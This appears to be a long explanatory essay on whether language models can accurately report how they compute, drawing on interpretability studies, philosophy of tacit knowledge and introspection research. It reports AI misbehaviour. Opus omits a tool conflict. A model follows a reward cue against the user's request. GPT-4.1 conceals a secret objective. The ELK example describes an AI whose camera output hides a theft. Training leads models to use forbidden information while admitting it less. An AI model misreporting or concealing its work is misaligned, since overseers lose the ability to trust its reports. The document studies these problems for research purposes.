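In one of their cases, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 and went back to that result. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem and that they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

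Here a translator came close to describing a procedure, since it indicated where the reported answer came from. But confirming the account required a circuit, and neither the description nor this part of the graph explains how Opus calculated 491. Each description covers only one activation at one layer, and an algorithm involves relations between many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model implements.

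### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to training that scores a description by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation's role correctly.

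They imagine a description with two parts. The first is that the state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part already allows the reconstructor to find the activation, the second adds nothing to the score. Deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false claim about the state's purpose, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the estimate. Researchers could distinguish the true claim from the false one by altering the state, because the two claims predict different effects.

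Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested some of their descriptions by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", and the description at the end of the first line referred to a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the results, and added it to the activation:

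*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here *α* sets the strength. With enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and ended it with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

That result might only mean that the edit made the word "mouse" more likely. A second test avoids this problem because its edit named no number. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered Opus with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random direction, so the edit must have affected something that came before the choice of number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the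 set-up on Anthropic's public service.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words had an effect. In their view, "penalty" leads the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, and the steering shows what happens there. That leaves open whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, because all three could respond in the same way. This reply is convincing within limits. The steering does give evidence about two descriptions, but it is a separate experiment from reconstruction, and a high reconstruction score can't substitute for steering on the thousands of descriptions that nobody tests.

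Another check is slightly more favorable to the score. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the descriptions, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But the claims concerned the input text, not the model's processing, and the differences were noisy. Šekrst and Geld add that false claims close to the topic mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness rather than truth. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) separately evaluates whether each claim is true of the activation and whether it is grounded in it, but not whether it describes the computation that follows.

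Suppose a verbaliser described an activation from Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 as "two-digit addition, 36 plus 59, carrying the 1, answer 95". The numbers would identify the activation well. The false claim about carrying might not make the description any less effective at this, and might even help if such claims tend to accompany sums of this kind. The verbaliser would also be likely to make this claim, because it began as a copy of Haiku and so learned from the same explanations of column addition. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises this general concern. It cites evidence that verbalisers often report their own knowledge instead of the target's, and notes that a verbaliser built from the same base model shares the target's assumptions.

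### Oracles that answer questions

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about the activations of another model, the target. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes one whose prompt contains the layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question. The researchers add the target's activations at the placeholders. They train the oracle on tasks with known answers, such as identifying which words came just before or after an activation, or what instructions the target had received.

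Researchers can ask an activation oracle directly about a procedure, for instance whether the model is carrying a digit, but the question also suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways to address problems such as invented details and vagueness, but the oracles became only slightly more capable.

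Another difficulty is text inversion, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the usual objection to such methods. A network that has learned to recover nearby text from an activation can reconstruct the prompt and base its description on that. An oracle that recovered "36 + 59" could output that the model was about to carry a 1 by guessing from the sum, as any reader might.

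Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these tools reveal more than the text does. They gave the language model Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim that some edit to the prompt would change the behaviour in it, then asked it to estimate the probability that the claim was true. Sometimes Opus could also make up to five queries to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either target model, Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-27B.

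Karvonen and colleagues, who had helped to develop two of these tools, tried to make them work by repeating the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google, varying the settings and having another model improve the prompts overnight. The tools improved some predictions, but misleading outputs cancelled out the gains. The result concerns behaviour that arose naturally and a predictor that could already read the whole transcript. It doesn't show that the tools are useless, because the same kinds of tool have helped in tests on models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide something.

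One reason for the failure is that the tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever described one as causing the other. For claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included such a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The translator could list what was present in the activations, but the predictor had to guess how those things were related. The Jacobian lens has a similar limitation, although it produces single words rather than sentences.

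### Testing a model that states its algorithm

None of these studies trained a model to state an algorithm that researchers had recovered from it. It would be easy to fine-tune Haiku to say, when asked, "I estimate the total and look up the last digit separately". That description would be true, but Haiku would be reciting it from training, as it did when it described carrying the 1.

A model could recite an explanation even without special training. Researchers published an account of Haiku's two paths in March 2025, and newer models may have been trained on it. If one of them now describes its addition as combining an estimate with a last digit, it may be repeating that account rather than reporting how it adds.

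In a better test, researchers would train a model on verified descriptions of how it performs many tasks other than addition, then ask it how it adds. Llama 3.1 8B would be a reasonable candidate, because Li and colleagues have already trained it to describe its features, and Feucht and colleagues have identified 28 neurons that its addition depends on. As a control, a second copy could be trained on the same descriptions, randomly assigned to the wrong tasks. If the second copy described addition just as well, the first copy's success would not have come from learning to match descriptions to its own circuits.

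The model's description of its method should also be compared with descriptions of that method by two other models. One should be a close relative with the same training, since Llama-3-8B did so well on features. The other should be given only the sums and the answers. If the target did better than both, that would suggest it was using something they lacked.

The most informative experiment would change how the model adds while leaving its answers the same. Researchers could fine-tune one copy until it used a different method, confirm the change by tracing the circuit, and then ask both copies the same question without training either further on descriptions. If the fine-tuned copy still described the old method, it would be reciting a learned description. If each copy described its own method, the researchers could look for shared components, as Atkinson and colleagues did for decision weights,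 and check whether altering the adding circuit altered the description.

The test needs two language models that give the same sums by different methods and can also talk about them. Making such a pair may be the hardest part of the test. Zhong and colleagues produced small transformers that add in measurably different ways by fixing the attention weights in some of them, but those networks can output only numbers.

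## What the researcher knows and what the model knows

Nanda and colleagues can write down the formula their small transformer uses to add, but the transformer can't. It is less clear whether they discovered something the network already knew or only something true of the network. When an engineer works out the equations for a swaying bridge, nobody thinks the bridge already knew them. A linguist who writes down a rule of English grammar is a harder case, because English speakers have followed the rule all their lives. Philosophers have argued about that case since the 1960s, and many of their arguments also apply to networks.

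### Fodor's argument from simulation

Most people can tie their shoes but can't list the nerve signals and muscle contractions involved. In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1968) argued that they know the list anyway. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, he held that if someone knows how to do something but can't explain how, they tacitly know the steps that the best possible machine simulation of their behaviour would run through. He relied on the principle that like effects have like causes. If a robot ties shoes just as a person does, and its instructions cause its behaviour, then similar instructions probably cause the person's.

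A program that computed Nanda and colleagues' five cosines would give the same answers as their network, so by this argument the network tacitly knows the steps of the rotation method. But a program that used the Pizza method or looked up the answers in a table would also match the network, so like effects can have different causes. This weakness in the argument matters less for networks than for people, because researchers can look inside a network and intervene, whereas Fodor had to infer the cause from behaviour.

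Another objection is that, by this argument, almost any mechanism would have knowledge. The best simulation of a pocket calculator would run through the steps of binary addition, but few people would say that the calculator knows them. Fodor could reply that his argument covers only things an organism already knows how to do. That excludes the calculator, but it also means that one must decide whether a network knows how to add before using the argument to show what else the network knows.

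The philosopher W. V. Quine used an example to distinguish rules that guide behaviour from rules that merely describe it. Two schools in Denmark teach English from different grammar books that allow exactly the same sentences. The pupils all end up speaking alike, so both sets of rules describe all of them, but each set guides only the pupils who learned it. To credit a network with knowing the rotation method, a researcher needs at least some evidence that the method guides its answers.

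### States that guide behaviour but are not beliefs

Fodor pictured a little man in the head who consults a manual on shoe-tying, and added that "surely whatever is his is yours". Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives reasons to doubt that what the little man knows is also known by the person. A subdoxastic state is a psychological state that helps produce beliefs but is not itself a belief.

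One of Stich's examples comes from vision experiments. Participants viewed two copies of a random dot pattern, one with each eye, and one copy had a section shifted sideways. They saw that section in front of the rest or behind it, but couldn't say why. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, although the participants had no belief about it.

According to Stich, beliefs have two characteristics that such states lack. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them, and beliefs combine freely with other beliefs to produce new ones. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. Even if your language system stores this rule, you won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule doesn't enter into that kind of reasoning. If you came to believe that the rule belongs to English grammar,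 you probably would.

Haiku's procedure for adding 36 and 59 seems to be subdoxastic in this sense. Haiku described it falsely, and the procedure's parts have a narrow range of uses. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 helps predict journal dates and astronomical measurements as well as plain sums, but it does the same job in each. The philosopher Gareth Evans thought a belief must serve many purposes. Someone who believes that a soup contains cyanide might refuse it, warn friends, serve it to enemies, or take a spoonful a day to build up immunity. A rat that has learned to avoid the soup will only avoid it. Haiku's lookup has more uses than the rat's response but far fewer than the belief.

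Researchers could adapt Stich's example to test a model. They might tell it that a made-up theory is false if the model adds by combining an estimate with a separately computed last digit, and then ask whether the theory is true. Having the circuit would not be enough for the model to conclude that the theory is false. A newer model that had read about Haiku's two paths might conclude this, but only in the way that a linguist can both store a rule and believe it. The belief would come from reading, so altering the circuit should not change it.

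Some of what Gurnee and colleagues found in the J-space is more like beliefs, because swapping one country for another usually changed the model's answers to several different questions. The same kind of swap failed with number words, so it is uncertain whether intermediate results of a calculation affect the answers to as many different questions.

A state could also have one of the two characteristics without the other. A later essay with the same title as Stich's, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who can consciously judge that a rule is true but doesn't infer from it that Chomsky is mistaken. Fine-tuning might produce something similar in a model, which would recite a correct description of its method when asked but never use that description in other reasoning. The question about the made-up theory would reveal this.

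The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that people can know a rule they have never put into words if, on seeing it stated, they would recognise it "from the inside" and not merely by observing their own behaviour. Stich doubted that this would work for grammar, because the rules are too technical for most speakers. A model might pick the right description of its method from a list, but this would not meet Nagel's requirement if the model had worked out the answer from what it had read about similar models.

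### One cause behind many sums

In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks*, Martin Davies (1990) proposed conditions under which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) explains these conditions and argues that language models can meet them. An earlier version of Davies's account built on a suggestion by Evans, and Heal (1994) called it the best available at the time.

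Davies placed tacit knowledge between storing a rule explicitly and retrieving it when needed, and merely behaving in a way that fits the rule. His main requirement for tacit knowledge is that when many of a system's responses share a pattern, one component is responsible for all of them.

Budding gives the example of a network that names the city where a landmark stands. It might have one component that handles every question about the Eiffel Tower, or it might have memorised the answer to each question separately. Both versions would answer "Paris", but a researcher could tell them apart by intervening. Changing the shared component would change the answers to all the questions about the tower, while changing one memorised answer would not affect the others.

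Davies also required that the inputs and outputs mean something, and that inputs with a shared meaning have a physical property in common that leads the system to process them in the same way. He thought neural networks would fail the second of these conditions, because the activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that language models place similar meanings close together in their activations, and that this closeness is enough for the model to process them in the same way.

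As evidence that one component can underlie many answers, Budding cites experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J. After such an edit, the model might say that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, even when researchers rephrased the question, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one strong new association might override several components that had originally supplied the answer "Paris". Budding calls the case for tacit knowledge preliminary, and also notes that Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits worked about as well in places other than where the fact seemed to be stored.

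Arithmetic provides a clearer test, though neither Davies nor Budding applies the conditions to it. Nanda and colleagues' network uses the same ten directions in its output weights for every sum and can't add without them. That is good evidence of a common cause. Earlier in training, the network got every training sum right but didn't yet depend on those directions. By Davies's standard, then, it acquired tacit knowledge of the rule for adding mod 113 some time after it had learned the answers to the training sums.

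This doesn't yet show that the network knows any trigonometry. The pattern in its answers is that *c* equals *a* + *b* mod 113, and a network using the Pizza method also has a common cause behind that pattern. Crediting a network with knowledge of more detailed steps would require applying Davies's conditions to a stage inside it, for example by treating the positions of *a* and *b* on a circle as inputs and the position of *a* + *b* as the output. There would then need to be evidence that the activations represent these positions and that a single mechanism gets from the input positions to the output position. Researchers have disagreed about this stage, so the case for tacit knowledge of the trigonometric steps is weaker than the case for tacit knowledge of the rule.

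A model that adds with a bag of heuristics may tacitly know many partial rules, because each neuron that follows one of the simple rules Nikankin and colleagues describe is a common cause of the model's answers to the problems that rule covers. But the researchers found no single mechanism that did the adding for every sum. If their account is right, the model doesn't tacitly know the rule for addition, even though its answers usually conform to it.

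Haiku falls between these cases. It uses the same lookup for every sum whose last digits are 6 and 9, so the lookup resembles tacit knowledge of one entry in a table. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B are closer to a common cause for addition as a whole, but they work in groups with different periods, so there may be several common causes.

Some philosophers would object that none of this is knowledge. To know that Paris is the capital of France, one needs some concept of a capital. The small transformer uses cosines, but only to do its own sums, so it is hard to say it has the concept of a cosine. Budding sets this dispute aside and uses "tacit knowledge" for a structure that causes and explains behaviour. The small transformer has tacit knowledge of its rule in that modest sense.

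Budding also distinguishes between tacit knowledge that just takes a lot of work to identify and tacit knowledge that has no meaningful description even in principle. The rotation method is the first kind, since Nanda and colleagues were able to describe it. The computations that Barez and colleagues think may have no faithful description in human language may be the second kind.

### Understanding a principle

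Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, go further and credit the small transformer with a form of understanding. They start from the common philosophical idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding in models:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images.
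- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects features into facts or keeps track of a changing situation. A transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello tracks the state of the board. When researchers changed a disc in its internal representation, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.
- **Principled understanding** replaces a store of separate facts with a principle that links them.

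Beckmann and Queloz use modular addition as their main example of principled understanding, because the network replaced memorised answers with a compact circuit. The circuit relies on true trigonometric identities and brings many facts under one procedure. They argue that it therefore meets the main conditions philosophers have proposed for understanding an explanation.

They call this understanding crystallised because training fixed it. Someone who understands why rotation works could apply it straight away to a clock with 60 positions, or use the same identities to solve a surveying problem. The network could do neither without further training. Training arguably found a principle, but the network can use it only for its 12,769 sums.

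In language models, a circuit of this kind also competes with others. Beckmann and Queloz describe these models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms running in parallel, from memorised text to general procedures, and cite 36 + 59 as an example. One study they discuss found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument, but other circuits, which respond to its content, can outweigh it. As a result, a model may reject a valid argument because a premise is absurd, such as "All vegetations are institutions". People also rely on shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people can override them and look for simpler principles. They conclude that a model's correct answers can't show whether it is using a principle or many heuristics.

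### Knowing how as knowing a fact

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that knowing how to add is a special case of knowing facts about adding. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, explains their view with the example of making espresso. Tiffany knows how to make an espresso if she knows, of some way of making one, that it is a way for her to make one, even if she can't put that way into words.

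The obvious difficulty is that someone can know such a fact without having the skill. Hannah, who can't ride a bicycle, might watch John ride and learn that this is a way for her to ride too. Stanley and Williamson reply that she also has to know the fact in a practical way, which they call a practical mode of presentation. They compare this to a man who sees himself in a mirror with his trousers on fire but takes the mirror for a window. He believes that the man he sees has burning trousers, but he doesn't realize that he is that man.

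If this view applied to the small transformer, both the network and Nanda's team would know that rotation is a way for the network to add. The network would know this practically and the researchers theoretically. The network could not state the fact, but that would not count against its knowing it, and the researchers' achievement would be to put existing knowledge into a new form.

But this requires the network to grasp a fact about itself. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, raises a similar problem with a dog called Pip. Pip clearly knows how to catch a Frisbee, so if knowing how is propositional knowledge, Pip must be able to grasp propositions. Whether dogs can do this is an open question. A network that outputs only the numbers 0 to 112 is much less likely than Pip to be able to grasp propositions.

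Stanley and Williamson could avoid this problem by denying that the network knows how to add. They don't think everything that goes on in a person involves knowing how. Hannah digests food but doesn't know how to digest it. The network might add in the way Hannah digests, in which case the researchers did not recover anything it knew.

Noë argues that the practical mode of presentation only moves Ryle's distinction elsewhere, because holding a fact practically still differs from holding it in other ways. This objection is persuasive for networks, because carrying out a rotation differs from stating that one has done so, whether we call these two kinds of knowledge or two ways of holding one fact. Researchers need the same experiments under either description to find out whether a model can do both.

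The same debate bears on what the researcher knows. Stanley and Williamson mention a ski instructor who can teach a difficult stunt but can't perform it. In a survey of 190 people that Barker cites, 81% judged that such an instructor knows how to do the stunts but is unable to do them. Barker disagrees with the usual interpretation of this case and thinks the instructor knows how one could perform the stunt, but not how he himself could. Noë also distinguishes knowing how something is done from knowing how to do it.

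Researchers who can describe a circuit are in a similar position. They know how the network adds, and could work through the rotations with a calculator. If the network uses a bag of heuristics instead, they could describe each rule but could hardly weigh hundreds of neurons' contributions in their heads.

### What people can report about their own skills

Psychologists have found similar gaps between what people do and what they say they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that position had mattered, nearly all denied it.

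Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, although they can often report the results. They thought people explain their choices with shared ideas about what usually causes such choices. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who only heard a description of the situation often gave the same explanations as the participants. An observer who sees only the text plays the outsiders' role in Ferrara's test of language models.

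Smith and Miller (1978) replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* that this conclusion was too sweeping. In many of the experiments, the researchers detected an influence by comparing groups, but each participant experienced only one condition and so could not make that comparison. Smith and Miller suggested asking when people can report their mental processes accurately, rather than whether they ever can.

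Their objection also applies to some of the research on models. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, a model that had seen an expert's opinion could not compare its answer with the one it gave when no expert appeared. The objection does much less to excuse Haiku's account of 36 + 59, because Haiku was describing steps within a single calculation and did not need to compare it with another run.

People can be confident in a description of their own skill that would make them fail if they followed it. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit Knowledge and Motor Skill*, studied people catching a ball. To reach a high ball, a catcher runs so that the upward angle of her gaze keeps increasing, but more and more slowly. Many participants could not recognise a description of this pattern, even just after making a catch. Some confidently chose descriptions that would have led them to miss the ball.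 Haiku's mistake was milder, since the method it described, carrying the 1, would have produced the right answer.

People sometimes use a strategy before they report it. In *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) asked children of about eight to solve problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. The shortcut is to ignore the 5s, because adding and subtracting the same number changes nothing. Many children started to answer too quickly to have done the full calculation but still said that they had done it. Nearly 90% of the children used the shortcut before they reported it, and most began to report it soon afterwards.

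When Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, it showed a similar delay, using its new decision weights well before it could report them accurately. Both results suggest that a failure to report a procedure may be temporary. But the children's shortcut was easy to describe in words they already knew, and decision weights are just a few numbers. The changing angle of a catcher's gaze and the way Haiku combines its two paths are harder to describe, so reports of them might never appear without help.

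The evidence about people is also less direct, because Siegler and Stern had to infer the shortcut from how fast the children answered, whereas Lindsey and colleagues could trace Haiku's circuit and change parts of it. The human studies make it less surprising that a capable system can be wrong about its own methods, but they don't show that the errors have the same causes in people and models.

### Turning recovered knowledge back into a skill

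A researcher's description of a procedure would be more useful if people could learn to do what the network does. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can, using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero plays better than any human but can't explain its moves.

The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse alternatives. They kept only those that seemed to represent something absent from human games. Each also had to be teachable, meaning that a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples and then choose better moves in new positions.

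Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they attempted new positions based on the same concepts, and all four did better than on the first set. However, no comparison group practised on unrelated positions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from general exposure to AlphaZero's style.

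The researchers had found each concept as a list of numbers, and they taught it to the grandmasters by showing them positions and good moves. If the grandmasters' improvement was real, they learned a skill from a network without anyone having to state it fully in words. They might then have the same difficulty as AlphaZero in explaining what they had learned.

The rotation method is the opposite case. Nanda and colleagues can state it precisely, and a programmer could code their formula in a few minutes. Few people could use it to add in their heads, because they would have to keep track of five sets of cosines. They can already do the same sum by adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more.

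## What this means for methods that rely on asking the model

People who want to know what a model did, knows or intends often just ask it. Asking is one form of elicitation, which covers any method of getting a model to reveal such things. It is cheap, and anyone with a chat window can do it. But Haiku's account of 36 + 59 was fluent and false, so it matters when an answer deserves trust. A useful self-report needs four things:

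- presence: the information exists in the model;
- access: the information is in a form that the model can put into words;
- honesty: the model tends to say truthfully what it can put into words;
- checking: someone can find out whether the report is true, at least for a sample of reports.

Lindsey and colleagues had traced the circuit, so Haiku's account could be checked against it. Nothing suggests that Haiku was hiding a method it could have described, so the problem is probably that it had no access to a representation of the method. It is doubtful that such a representation even exists. Haiku's weights carry out the method, but that doesn't mean anything in the model represents it, any more than a falling stone represents the law of gravity.

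A model can also have information that is hard to reach by asking. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions and asked for the words they defined. Given a definition of "unilateralism", the open model Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, although it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order. When told that the word began with *u*, it answered correctly in 20 of 20 attempts, compared with 0 of 20 new attempts without the letter. Across six models, giving the correct first letter for English words the models had missed raised the success rate 50 percentage points above that of a plain retry. The controls could not rule out that the models built some of these words from the clue and the definition instead of retrieving them.

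The models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating the words they could name from the ones they couldn't, but signals the researchers computed from the models did separate them. Xia and colleagues advise anyone building a system that needs this information to "measure the model rather than ask it".

### Honesty without access

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) show how well honesty training can work. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret objective. In one, it had to organise travel for a conference while booking only American Airlines flights, although these were far more expensive. They instructed it to keep the objective confidential.

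The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted its secret objective and almost never claimed one it didn't have. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives admitted with the share of admissions that are correct, was 0.98, versus 0 for the original. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

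In these tasks, the objective was written in the model's instructions, so it was clearly present and the model could access it. The fine-tuned model could also report on work it had not done, because the objective was in the text. When the researchers questioned it about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, it recovered fewer details than it had about its own tasks but still did far better than the original model. Li, Phuong and Tan acknowledge that their method assumes a model can verbalise its objective, and that a model might learn an objective in training without being able to verbalise it.

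They also tested what kind of honesty the training teaches, using very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. When the model was trained to correctly call those answers false, most of the improvement in admitting secret objectives disappeared. When it was trained to call them true, as it apparently believed, much of the improvement came back. The training seems to work by getting the model to say what it believes. If Haiku's only account of how it adds is the one it learned from textbooks, such training would make it sincerely say "I carried the 1."

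*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a related approach, OpenAI's confessions from 2025, in which the model writes a separate confession after its main answer and is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well it did the task. These confessions missed little of the misbehaviour in OpenAI's tests. Separating the rewards means that a model risks less reward by admitting that it ignored an instruction or took a shortcut, but it doesn't give the model new information about its own workings. A model that doesn't know how it adds still can't accurately describe its method in a confession.

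A different kind of training rewards explanations that match the results of an experiment. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and checked whether the model's answer changed. Suppose the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers "to be helpful". If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention that word.

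The researchers first trained two small models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between their predictions and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66. Yet when the same models explained their answers, they still struggled to mention the words they had correctly identified as influential. Cheah and colleagues then trained models on the explanations themselves, with this reward:

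reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word exactly when the word changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

The correlation between influence and mention reached 0.664, and 0.691 on one set of questions not used in training. Training on random words helped much less when the insertion was a user's stated opinion, and it helped in only one of the two models.

This reward can improve access as well as honesty because it depends on what happened rather than on the model's beliefs. It is possible only because researchers can easily run the experiment by asking the question again without the word. No equally easy experiment reveals how a model added two numbers.

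### What each method depends on

The usual ways of asking a model about itself depend on these four conditions to different degrees:

| Method | What it depends on most | What it might give for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, such as "Did you add column by column?" | Access, and wording that doesn't suggest the answer | "Yes", whether or not it is true |
| Post hoc explanation | Access to a computation that has already finished | "I carried the 1" |
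| Reading the chain of thought | The model doing its work in the text | The written steps, but not how the network carried out each one |
| Trained confession | Honesty | A sincere "I carried the 1" |

The wording of a question can affect the answer even when the model has the information. Li, Phuong and Tan got the best results when they began with a multiple-choice question and moved on to open ones. The model denied or refused more often when they opened with a question like "What is your secret objective?" Barez and colleagues warn that models can give contradictory explanations when someone rephrases a question, and that they may tend to confirm whatever hypothesis the question contains.

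A chain of thought partly avoids the problem of access, since the model and everyone else can read the written steps. It still depends on honesty, and models often leave out what influenced them. Translators such as natural language autoencoders avoid the problem of honesty by not asking the model, but someone still has to check the translation.

### A reporter that says what a human would believe

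*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a problem that resembles Haiku's mistake. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many plans, predicts what the security camera would show after each one, and chooses a plan whose video looks good to people. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video accurately, the AI must in some sense know about the swap or the tampering, and the problem is how to make it report what it knows.

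An obvious solution is to add a second output, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator translates the AI's internal information about the diamond into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Both give the same answers in the simple situations, so training does not favor the honest one. If a thief has taken the diamond but the video still shows it, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

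Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse. If the people who provide those answers wrongly believe that the diamond is safe, the human simulator reproduces their mistake and scores well, while the direct translator loses points for answering correctly.

It is also hard to design a reward that selects the honest reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. A dishonest reporter could also earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person might believe in after seeing the video. Its answers would then vary without revealing what the AI knew.

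A human simulator would give an answer like "I carried the 1", because someone who saw only "36 + 59 = 95" would probably assume that the model had used column addition. Ferrara's control, an observer who sees only the text, tests whether a model's explanation could be guessed in this way.

The comparison fails in an important respect, because Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions about something "out there" in the world. The guard AI needs information about the tampering to predict the video, so an honest reporter has something to translate. Haiku needs to represent 6, 9 and "ends in 5" in order to add, but it can do this without representing the fact that it adds by two parallel paths, so an honest reporter might find nothing to translate.

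Training a reporter on procedures would also be harder in one way. People can label the simple situations in the vault correctly because they can see what happened. There are no such easy cases when a model adds 36 and 59 in a single pass. Without a circuit diagram, people would have to guess the procedure, and most would guess column addition every time, so most of the labels would be wrong.

One of Christiano and colleagues' examples does concern a mechanism. Bob says that the capital of France is Paris. Normally it would be fair to explain that he learned this in school, even if nobody knows how his brain stores it. But if someone had replaced the relevant part of his brain with a tiny machine that computes the answer, that explanation would be plainly wrong, although "Paris" would still be correct. On this view, an honest reporter doesn't have to describe every mechanism, but it must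 not confirm a familiar story when something else happened. By analogy, Haiku's mistake was to name a particular method, when it could have said "I worked it out" without describing its circuit.

### Rewards for plausible explanations

Imitating people may be enough to explain Haiku's false account, but later training could make such accounts more common if it rewards explanations that look good. In this kind of training, a reward model, a network that stands in for a human judge, scores the text a model produces. The reward model has no access to the computation behind the text, so it can't distinguish a true account from a false but plausible one.

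In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B algebra problems along with a "math book" that included the solution to each problem, and told it not to use the solutions. The reward model gave high scores to correct answers but marked down responses that mentioned using the book. When the researchers generated 16 responses to each problem and kept the highest-scoring one, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

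Some of that gain in accuracy may have come from better working rather than copying, so a second experiment is more informative. The researchers trained models on the reward model's preferences, then compared their answers with and without the forbidden information. They did this for the algebra problems and for a task that required choosing a pronoun without relying on gender stereotypes. In seven of eight comparisons, training made the answers depend more on the forbidden information. Admissions of using it increased by less or became rarer.

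The same pressure could affect explanations of arithmetic. Suppose a model gives two accounts of 36 + 59, the first describing column addition and the second describing Haiku's two paths. A grader who reads only the text can check every step of the first account and may find the second vague or careless. If graders prefer the first, training will favour it even in a model that has learned to give the second. Barez and colleagues warn that rewarding helpful responses can encourage convincing but made-up explanations. No experiment has shown that rewards had this effect on Haiku.

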